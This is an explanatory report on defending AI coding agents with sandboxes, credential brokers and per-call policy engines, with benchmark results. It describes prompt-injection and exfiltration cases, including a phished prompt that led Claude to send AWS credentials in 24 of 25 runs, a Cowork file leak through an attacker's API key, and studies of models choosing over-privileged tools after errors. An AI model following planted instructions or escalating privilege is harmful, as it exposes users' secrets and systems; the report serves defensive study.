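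A sandbox can reduce both interruptions and risk because it replaces human approval, a weak check, with a firmer one. People seem to miss most dangerous commands when they answer prompts, so removing the prompt for a command that can't reach outside the project folder loses little safety. The remaining prompts are mostly for actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, such as connecting to a new host, which a developer can judge more easily than a line of shell code.

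How much a developer gains from a sandbox depends on what they did before. Wiesen found that Windows users without one had two poor choices. They could approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access. A sandbox spares the first group most of their interruptions. The second group had no interruptions, so a sandbox makes them safer but adds some prompts and failures. The 84% figure doesn't apply to them, and it doesn't measure how many attacks a sandbox stops.

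Many developers apparently don't think sandboxes are worth the trouble, or haven't tried them. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. He recruited through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and he treats the result as an informal signal. The complaints he collected included awkward file sharing and having to set up tools and logins again. He later built a sandbox that competes with the ones he assessed.

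### Configuration, exceptions and retries

Claude Code's sandbox needs no installation on a Mac. On Linux, the developer installs two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to the system's security policy. Claude Code doesn't have a sandbox for native Windows. After that, Anthropic describes the effect on speed as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower, and most of the trouble comes from individual tools. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide covers many of them:

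- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox.
- The test runner Jest may hang until the developer switches off a helper program called watchman.
- On a Mac, git can't connect over SSH, and tools such as GitHub's `gh` may fail when they verify a site's security certificate.
- Most database clients can't reach even an allowed host, because they don't send their traffic through the proxy.
- On Linux, a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a test server running elsewhere on the same machine.

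Some fixes open the sandbox only slightly, for example by allowing one more folder or host. Others let a tool run outside it. If a developer exempts `docker compose`, which starts a group of containers, it runs with the developer's full access. The agent can edit the project file that controls what it does, just as it can change what a pre-approved `npm test` runs.

OpenAI's published settings prevent its staff from running Codex without a sandbox. The network policy allows OpenAI's own sites and Microsoft's login page without asking, and blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com. But the settings also make a developer's whole `~/development` folder writable, so a mistake in one project can affect every other project there. A few commands that only inspect code contributions or servers may run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network limits block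 requests or prompt users, and where the settings still need tuning, but it doesn't say how many hours this takes.

Tasks that need the network are a particular problem because few projects can be built without downloading packages. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex starts with a setup phase that has network access and any passwords the project needs. Codex then removes the passwords, and the agent works offline unless the developer has allowed internet access. Wang and Zheng make the same distinction on the developer's own machine, where installing packages needs the network but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. This works less well when the agent needs another package halfway through. Researchers have used benchmarks to measure how many tasks fail without network access.

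When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, this normally brings up a prompt with "unsandboxed" in the title. But if the developer once clicked "don't ask again" for `curl`, a program that transfers data over the web, the saved rule also lets `curl` rerun outside the sandbox without a prompt. Allow-rules that developers created to avoid interruptions can therefore remove the sandbox's limits on programs an attacker would want to use. In bypass mode, commands can rerun outside the sandbox without a prompt even if no such rule exists.

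Anthropic provides a strict setting that rules out the second attempt. Another setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of continuing without one as it does by default. Both settings strengthen the boundary but make it more likely to block legitimate work. A developer with a task due that day can see this disruption immediately, but will see the benefit only if something goes wrong.

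### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves outside

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, searching the web and fetching pages run outside it, under permission rules. So if a developer blocks a secrets file in the sandbox's settings, a shell command can't open the file, but the built-in reading tool still can. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts also doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages. The University of Vermont tells its users that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

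MCP servers on the developer's machine run with the developer's full access, and so do Claude Code's hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic therefore says the built-in sandbox isn't enough for an agent that works unattended. It recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate version of the same sandbox software, so that the limits also cover the tools and hooks.

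When someone opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three ways for a project to act before that question appeared. The most direct one also used a hook, which an attacker put in the project's settings file. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook, so just opening the project to review a stranger's contribution was enough to run the attacker's code. The shell sandbox wouldn't have contained the code, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it reads a project's settings.

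### A phished prompt in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran a company-authorised exercise to test what happens when the harmful instruction comes from the user. The researcher emailed an employee a friendly request to paste a prompt into Claude Code and run it. The prompt looked like a list of routine setup steps, but one step told the agent to read the file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

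The 24 successes in 25 runs show that the first success wasn't luck. They don't measure how often such attacks work in general, because all the runs used one prompt that had already fooled someone.

Anthropic's defences in the model and its classifiers are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had typed the instruction, so there was no departure to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same list would have done the same. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had just been deceived. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case. If the agent can't open the credentials file, or can't connect to the attacker's address, it makes no difference who wrote the instruction or how convincing it was.

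However, Claude Code's sandbox might not have stopped this attack with its default settings. It leaves the credentials file readable, and in Manual mode it asks the user about an unknown address, but in this case the user believed the task was genuine. In bypass mode the connection would go through without a prompt. To stop this attack, a company has to forbid reading the file and make the proxy refuse unlisted hosts without asking the user.

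When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths in its rules against reading files to the limits that the operating system enforces. A rule then blocks a Python script as well as the built-in reading tool. The network proxy is more disruptive, because it blocks every new package source or documentation site until someone adds it to the list of allowed sites. Data can still leave through a site on the list.

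## Brokers that keep credentials away from the agent

A sandbox can stop an agent from reading the developer's keys, but some tasks need a key. For example, the agent has to send its fix for issue 212 to GitHub, which accepts it only with a valid access token. If the token is inside the sandbox, a planted instruction can get the agent to copy it out through any site on the egress allowlist. A broker holds the token outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request on the agent's behalf.

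### A push to GitHub

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, and the developer's GitHub token never enters it. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, a push worked like this:

1. The agent runs `git push`. The git program in the virtual machine contacts a proxy outside it, using a limited credential made for the session.
2. The proxy verifies this credential and checks that the push is going to the right repository and branch.
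3. If so, the proxy attaches the developer's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
4. GitHub accepts or rejects the change, and the proxy returns the result.

Anyone who stole the session credential would get a short-lived pass to the proxy instead of a token for the developer's GitHub account.

The proxy no longer limits pushes to the session's current branch, a restriction that Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described in July 2026. Anthropic's newer documentation says the proxy rejects branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. That depends on the repository's rules, which GitHub applies to the access the developer connected. As Anthropic acknowledges, a rule that the developer's access can bypass therefore doesn't stop the agent. If the maintainer of the date library has never protected the main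 branch, a hijacked session could push a back door to it.

When the agent uses GitHub's API, which programs use to read and change issues and other data, the proxy still blocks requests for any repository that isn't attached to the session.

### Hiding a key and narrowing its powers

The git proxy hides the token and narrows what the agent can do with it. Some brokers do little more than hide the credential. The network secrets feature in Claude Code's cloud sessions lets a developer store a key for another service and list the hosts that should receive it. A proxy adds the key to requests for those hosts after the requests leave the virtual machine. The agent never sees the key, but it can use any function the key unlocks at those hosts. Every other session in the same environment can do the same, whoever started it, until someone deletes the key.

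Hiding a key is still useful because a thief can use a stolen one from anywhere until its owner cancels it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents at a healthcare company, reports an audit that found keys in shell startup files, in configuration files that any user could read and in project folders. The new design moves the keys into a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through that container, within its limits on destination, rate and size, but can't take the keys.

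Those requests still carry the company's authority, so the confused deputy problem remains. Hardy's user overwrote the billing records through the compiler without ever holding its licence. In the same way, the report in issue 212 might contain an instruction to copy part of a private file into a public comment. If the agent followed it, the broker would attach a valid token and GitHub would publish the comment. *AI Identity* (2026) makes this point about OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. OAuth can confirm that a token is valid and has the right permissions, but not that the agent is using it for the right purpose.

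GitHub tries to address both problems in Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on repositories without supervision. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent with "zero access to secrets". One trusted container holds the logins for the agent's tools, and another holds the token for the language model. An agent without secrets could still flood a repository with pointless issues or add objectionable links, so it isn't allowed to write to GitHub directly. It queues its changes, and after it exits, a series of fixed checks filters them. The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, for example at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) in a run. The checks can also remove web addresses. One drawback is that the agent can't see how GitHub responds to a change and correct it in the same run.

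*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) narrows the agent's authority at the broker. The broker offers the agent specific actions, such as a web request that must fit a fixed form, instead of lending it a hidden key. This is close to Hardy's capability, and the agent can't pass it on. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

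### Files sent through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine, but a third party showed Anthropic that an attacker could still steal the user's files. A malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

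Cowork's network proxy allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. The proxy checked the destination but not whose account the request would use. The user's credentials stayed safe, but the attacker didn't need them. Keeping credentials away from an agent doesn't stop it from using ones that an attacker supplies.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Cowork issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks headers that would let a request make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic had to put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. The agent's code could presumably bypass the check if it gained control of the virtual machine.

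Anthropic now recommends treating each entry in a domain allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function that an agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. A site that hosts code for download, for example, usually also accepts uploads from many accounts. A Claude Code cloud session can contact Anthropic's API even with network access turned off, and Anthropic warns that data may leave that way.

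To narrow such a grant, the proxy has to parse the service's requests well enough to identify the account and operation in each one. That takes more work than checking a domain name against a list, and it still leaves some gaps. Silverlock acknowledges that his own stricter design can't prevent a leak if an attacker has compromised an approved destination.

### Gateways for external tools

A gateway between an agent and its MCP servers, the programs that give it extra tools, can also keep credentials away from the agent. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a proxy receives the tool call with a token for the session, fetches the matching login from a vault and calls the outside service. Neither the model nor the harness receives the login.

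A gateway can also check which agent is making a request and which tools it may use. The one in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) removes forbidden tools from the list the model sees, then checks again when the model makes a call, in case a planted instruction or a mistake has led the model to name a tool that wasn't on the list. Silverlock points out that MCP's authorisation standard doesn't define rules for individual tools or their arguments, so someone has to add those separately.

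These checks only apply to calls that go through the gateway. If a coding agent has a shell and can find a GitHub token on the disk, it can contact GitHub directly. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A scan of the agent's configuration warns about built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
- A closed network makes the gateway the agent's only way out.
- A credential broker keeps every secret on the gateway. The agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real value only after it has authorised the call.

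Anthropic notes that a remote tool's behaviour can change at any time, so the developer's original decision to trust it may no longer apply. With a tool installed locally, the developer can read the code and stay on one version. A gateway could compare a remote tool's current description with the approved one, but it can't detect a change in code on someone else's server. It can still limit the damage by controlling what data and permissions the tool receives.

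Anthropic reviews the tools in its own directory but, according to its security documentation, doesn't security-audit any MCP server. It advises testing tools from outside the directory on fake data first. It also inspects what tools return before the model reads it, although this adds delay. If a poisoned tool result leads the agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised call.

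A gateway's design may affect how often attacks succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on 524 ordinary and adversarial tasks, with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Some gateways gave the agent the full list of tools at the start, while others let it look up what it needed. With the stronger of two models, both designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often when the agent looked tools up. Nearly all of the difference came from attacks that used malicious tools, perhaps because the agent saw fewer of those tools' descriptions. The attack tasks covered customer records, finance and travel, so the result may not carry over to coding. It also doesn't measure the benefit of hiding credentials.

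### Tokens that expire with the task

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials agents usually get as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Programs near the agent can read and copy them, and anyone with a copy can use it. The credentials may also stay valid long after the agent has finished. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices for protecting them.

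Silverlock proposes issuing a new token for each task. In one of his examples, the token would let the agent read three named database tables for ten minutes. The token would work only with a second key that the harness holds, so a thief who copied the token alone couldn't use it.

The expiry time stops someone from using the token next week, and the second key stops them from using it on another machine. Neither helps much once a planted instruction has redirected the agent, because the agent is using the token on the right machine before it expires, and ten minutes is long enough to copy a database table. Only the narrow scope limits what the agent can do then. Existing standards for binding a token to a key cover only a request's method and address, so the harness has to check the request's contents itself.

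Cloud coding services already narrow agents' permissions somewhat. In Ellipsis' *Cloud Agents*, an example agent that rewrites pull request descriptions has permission to read code and edit pull requests, but not to push code. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a token that gives the agent only the permissions that both the user and the app have.

Anthropic argues against relying on narrow scopes alone, because that approach assumes a model can't do much harm with a limited token, which may stop being true as models improve. So it also keeps tokens where the agent's code can't reach them. But the agent can still send requests through the broker and may find unexpected uses for a hidden token, so developers still need to choose the token's scope carefully.

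### What brokers cost developers

#### Integration and scope

Each service needs its own integration because services differ in how they accept logins and describe operations. Claude Code's cloud sessions can clone from GitHub and open pull requests there. A developer who uses GitLab or Bitbucket can upload a copy of the project, but the session can't push its work back. Network secrets work with more services, but only those that accept connections from the internet. Companies that manage their own encryption keys can't save network secrets.

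*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Alibaba Cloud, which runs a gateway for MCP tools. Early versions of MCP had no standard login method, so tool makers invented their own, and the protocol went through four versions in 13 months. The gateway handles these differences so that each tool's developers don't have to, but Alibaba's engineers must keep the gateway up to date.

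The permissions a service offers may also be too coarse. Ellipsis's agent needs to edit one description at a time, but its token allows changes to pull requests generally. A broker can add a finer check, but that may break legitimate work. Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main API formats, so the standard commands for handling issues and pull requests fail. The error message gives an alternative that works for most purposes, but some GitHub features, including its current project boards, are available only through GraphQL.

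#### Delay

Developers have almost no direct evidence of how much a credential broker slows an agent down. There appear to be no published latency figures for Claude Code's git proxy. The closest measurements come from related components, mostly taken by the people who built them:

| Source | What it measured | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Converting a call between formats in Alibaba's gateway | At most 0.143 ms at the median |
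| *Cartograph* (2026) | A local gateway compared with a direct MCP call, over ten trials | About 5 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call* (2026) | A permission check before each tool call | 53 ms at the median in the cloud, 174 ms locally |

The cloud figure for the permission check excludes the request's travel time to and from the server. Even so, 50 checks at 53 milliseconds would add less than three seconds to a task, less time than many developers would spend reading a single approval prompt. A gateway can also save time. Alibaba's picks out relevant tools for the model, which Li and colleagues report made tool selection 8.9 times faster. None of these figures covers the total time a push takes through a credential broker.

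#### Failures and debugging

A broker gathers secrets in one place, so attackers have more reason to target it. It can also have faults, as Cowork's proxy did. Silverlock wants the shared part of his system to refuse requests when it can't make a decision, so a fault there would also stop legitimate work.

When a request fails, the developer has to work out whether the cause is the code, the token, the service or the broker. In NVIDIA's tutorial for OpenShell, its sandbox software, the proxy's policy blocks a push to GitHub even though the token is valid. The user has to find the refusal in the logs and change the policy. If two network secrets stored in Claude Code have host lists that partly overlap, the proxy sends only one of them, and the settings page doesn't mark the conflict.

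#### Adoption and measured benefit

It is also unclear how many developers use brokers. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) sorts the security settings of coding agents into ten mechanisms, and credential brokers aren't among them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, found only two papers for its category on identity and credential delegation, both proposals. There seems to be no published test that runs the same coding tasks and attacks with and without a credential broker to measure its effects on task completion and attack success rate.

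## Rules that check each tool call

A policy engine checks every call the model makes to any tool, including file edits and shell commands, before the call runs, whereas a credential broker checks only requests to the services whose keys it holds. The engine applies written rules through ordinary code, so the same call under the same rules always produces the same decision, regardless of what text the model has just read.

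Developers can't assume their agent has rules that check each tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorise each call. An agent with a file-editing tool can then edit any file the tool can reach.

### From a proposed call to a decision

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an engine that works with 14 such frameworks. When the model proposes a call, AEGIS pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway, which handles them in four steps:

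1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested inside other data. If there is too much to extract, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as the locations of password files, and gives the call a risk level.
3. It checks the call against the operator's own policies.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

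Other engines call these three answers allow, deny and ask.

In a test of 1,000 calls, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries containing an "or" condition. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues compiled from known techniques. They also wrote AEGIS's patterns to catch known techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would block new ones.

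The 22 patterns work as a denylist, which blocks the actions it lists and allows everything else. An allowlist allows only the actions it lists. If someone forgets an entry in an allowlist, harmless work gets blocked and the developer notices at once, whereas a missing entry in a denylist lets a dangerous action through, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Shell text and typed requests

Rules for shell commands are hard to write because there are many ways to write the same command. A rule that searches the text for a forbidden phrase has to cover all of them. A typed request has separate fields, such as an operation from a fixed list and a file path, so the engine can compare each field with what the rule permits.

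For the agent fixing issue 212, a rule on typed requests might look like this:

```
tool: edit_file
  allow  if path is inside date-library/src or date-library/tests
  ask    if path is date-library/package.json
  deny   otherwise
```

The agent can edit the date parser without asking. If it tries to follow an instruction in the stranger's report to change the script that runs when the developer opens a terminal, the engine blocks the edit. The middle line keeps the agent from quietly changing what a pre-approved `npm test` runs. But the agent can still put harmful code in a test file, and the test runner will execute it.

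*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, an engine that checks coding agents' tool calls. CapScope resolves each path to the actual file before checking it, because one file can have several names. It also breaks each shell command into its parts and checks them against a list of permitted programs and arguments, which is more reliable than searching the command's text. The paper still recommends a sandbox, because permitted test runners execute the project's code and permitted search commands can read files outside the agent's folder.

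CapScope can also give different permissions to different agents working on the same task. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the output of a test run contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. A single policy for the whole task would allow this edit, because fixing the bug requires editing the source code. CapScope can let one agent run tests and another edit code. The agent that reads the test output then can't make the edit, although it might repeat the instruction to the agent that can.

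The CapScope test used five Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of place, such as source comments and test output. Each combination was run three times under CapScope and three times under each of three less restrictive setups, some of which applied one policy to the whole task. The planted action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with the other setups. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the others. Five tasks are too few to show how often the policy would block something an ordinary repair needs, but they are real coding tasks, which most tests of policy engines lack.

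### What the rules can refer to

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; paper since revised) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes a new policy that also allows the tools for that. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If the new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it adds any, someone or something has to approve it.

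One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver will classify the proposal as an addition. But the legitimate request to use Slack was also an addition and also came from an email, and the solver can't determine which one the user would want. The approver makes that decision. An operator can set it to reject all additions, accept them all or ask a person, but accepting them all removes the protection.

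Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so a person would see few requests. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands in approval prompts, but a request such as "allow sending email to this address" may be easier to judge than a shell command.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which attaches security labels to each agent, tool and database, records how information moves between them, and applies rules to the whole path. Such a rule could let the bug-fixing agent comment freely on public issues until it reads a private file, and require approval for any comment after that. A rule that checks each call on its own can't do this, because the comment tool and its arguments may be the same before and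 after the agent reads the file.

Ji and colleagues report that none of the attacks they tested succeeded. But they assume that an agent exceeds its privileges only when hostile input prompts it to, so their result doesn't cover overeager actions.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler rules. It first lists an agent's tools by reading and running the agent's code, then labels each tool low-risk or high-risk. By default, a tool that changes something outside the agent is high-risk. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools it named, and a separate model judges each call from a short summary of the task's progress.

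That summary draws on tool output, so text planted there could in principle influence the judge. The default labels would also send almost every file edit and command to the judge, and these are a coding agent's main work.

| | Progent | SEAgent | AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule can refer to | Tool names and arguments | Labels, and the path information has taken | Risk labels, and the tools proposed at this step |
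| Who sets the rules | A model drafts them; an approver decides on additions | Operators can customise the policies | Software labels the tools; operators can relabel them |
| Attack success | AgentDojo: from 39.9% to 1.0%; Agent Security Bench: from 70.3% to 3.9% | 0% on the attacks tested | Lower than with AgentDojo's four built-in defences |
| Task completion | Maintained | Same as the unprotected agent | Higher than the unprotected agent |
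| Overhead | Approval for 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo | About the same latency | About 1.85 times the latency and twice the cost |

All of these results come from the systems' own developers, and the main attack tests weren't coding tasks. These rules suit an AI office assistant, which usually has a specific tool for each job, such as sending a message. A coding agent does much of its work through a shell, a single tool that can do almost anything.

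The developers also disagree about whether Progent reduces task completion. Betser and colleagues describe a clear loss, while Shi and colleagues say it maintained completion. Betser's team took the figures for competing systems from those systems' papers and didn't rerun the systems, and the revised Progent may differ from the version the team cited.

These systems all aim for least privilege, but there may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. MiniScope, an earlier system, ranks permissions by whether one includes another, then chooses the set with the lowest total cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that its developers don't discuss whether only one set has the lowest cost. Suppose an agent could do a job with read access to every repository or with write access to one. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on the cost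 someone assigned to each.

### When agents choose more power than they need

A policy engine can also hide tools from the agent, as AgenTRIM does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to apply least privilege: the set of visible tools, the individual call, its arguments, the data it returns and the permissions an agent passes to its helpers. Hiding a tool matters most when the policy would otherwise let the agent choose between a narrow tool and a powerful one.

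Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how 11 models choose between narrow and powerful tools. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered three of each, and any of the six could finish the task alone. The first call to a narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The team counted how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

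Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. In the coding scenarios, the rate was 6.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.4% for GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. Errors made models more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in another 13 and after trying two in another 35.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce the unnecessary use of powerful tools. In one small model, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing the rate of unnecessary use for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

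Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper fix on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry at the same level after an error. Here are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of their eight models:

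| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate by the original measure, but mostly because the model tried all three narrow tools before using a powerful one. A second call to any narrow tool would have worked. The instruction was more effective than the labels at stopping the model from using powerful tools at all. Combining the two was most effective, but even with both, the model used a powerful tool in almost four out of ten scenarios.

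Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios. It typically tried each narrow tool once, got three errors and reported the failure. Parkinson and colleagues consider this behavior safe in terms of privilege, but a developer would have to finish the work.

Both studies used temporary errors, not policy refusals. But a refusal is also a failed call, so a strict rule could lead a model to use a more powerful tool that the same policy allows. An operator who knows that a narrow tool is enough can avoid this by removing the powerful one.

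### Rules and a sandbox in 313 test cases

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures how much rules achieve before and after adding a sandbox. Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a sensitive action can't also approve it. In Jing's design, a planner proposes actions, a gate checks them against 17 rules, an executor runs only those that pass, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate takes both shell text and typed requests as input.

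The test had 313 cases:

- 54 harmless tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions
- 122 attempts to get a dangerous action past the rules by expressing it another way
- 31 attacks on the approval process, such as changing a file after approval
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Five of the 122 disguised actions couldn't have run on the machine under any setup, so Jing calculated attack success from the other 117.

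| Setup | Attack success | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Text gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The text gate stopped 64 attacks that had succeeded under direct execution and refused no harmless tasks. The full architecture stopped 15 more, but it added typed requests, logging and stricter fault handling together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. A version that accepted only typed requests let through 4 of 18 attacks, but 18 attacks are too few to compare with the other results. Adding the sandbox, with no other changes, stopped another 27 attacks.

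These figures count a request as allowed if the gate refers it to a person, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. The results would be better if an attentive person reviewed those requests. The 7.7% covers only disguised actions. Jing also reports that the sandboxed system wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous actions. That figure is consistent with a share of the 74 openly dangerous cases, and it presumably includes requests referred to a person.

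The sandbox blocked 6 of the 54 harmless tasks. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. This happened partly because the gate allowed work in the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Making both layers allow the same folders would probably let some of these tasks through.

#### The modelled sandbox

Jing's sandbox results come partly from a program that predicts what the sandbox would do. The program first predicted 11 refusals of harmless tasks, and Jing removed five after finding that it had misclassified reading as writing.

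Jing then ran 94 of the attack commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The program had predicted a similar rate, 7.7%, but none of these five was among the attacks it predicted would succeed. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted folder, because the sandbox didn't restrict deletions on another drive.

A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. The sandbox blocked 45 commands that ran without it, and no command ran only when the sandbox was on.

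#### Models told to seek approval

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace the gate. Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each model judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous actions. Based on each model's majority answer, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised actions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59.

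These rates overstate the danger when a person answers the agent's approval requests. Jing again counts "ask for approval" as permission, although the instruction required the agent to ask, so the rates describe an agent that can approve its own requests. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked in 32.7% of all its calls.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, even with the setting that should minimise random variation. They cost an average of $0.22 per decision, while the gate made no model calls.

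#### Approvals, logs and four defects

In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action but didn't check the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, none of the seven worked. In the main benchmark, having the executor check the file again just before running it raised the block rate for attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%.

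Approvals also remained valid after use, so an attacker could reuse an old one. The system blocked 77.8% of these attempts before Jing made approvals single-use, and all of them afterwards.

The log caused the other problems. With an empty log, a check took 4 to 6 milliseconds. At 50,000 lines, which Jing estimates a busy installation would reach in a month or two, finding a recent approval alone took 164 milliseconds. Reading the log from the end cut this to under a millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. When eight processes wrote to the log at once, it lost 31% of the records until Jing added a lock, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

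Jing missed four defects when reviewing the design and found them by running tests. Three were the replaced file, the reusable approval and the lost records. The fourth was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of certain types, which looked like stricter security in the overall results.

Jing built the system, wrote the test cases and ran everything on one Windows computer. Jing finalized the cases before evaluating any version, which reduced the temptation to adjust them, but they still cover only attacks that Jing thought of. The 23-point improvement from adding the sandbox is therefore more informative than the 7.7% figure, which could be quite different with another attacker or machine.

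### Who writes the rules and keeps them current

Writing rules for a task requires knowing what the task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Users may also put off deciding what to allow, as participants in Yan's experiment did by setting most of their rules to "ask".

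A model can write many of these rules, and the main design choice is what it may read first. CapScope's model receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The engine then fixes the permissions before the agent opens any file, so nothing inside a file can widen them. But the model has to predict which files and commands the repair will need. CapScope can ask the developer to approve a missing permission, but Bouras and colleagues turned this off in their test. They also didn't test instructions hidden in file names.

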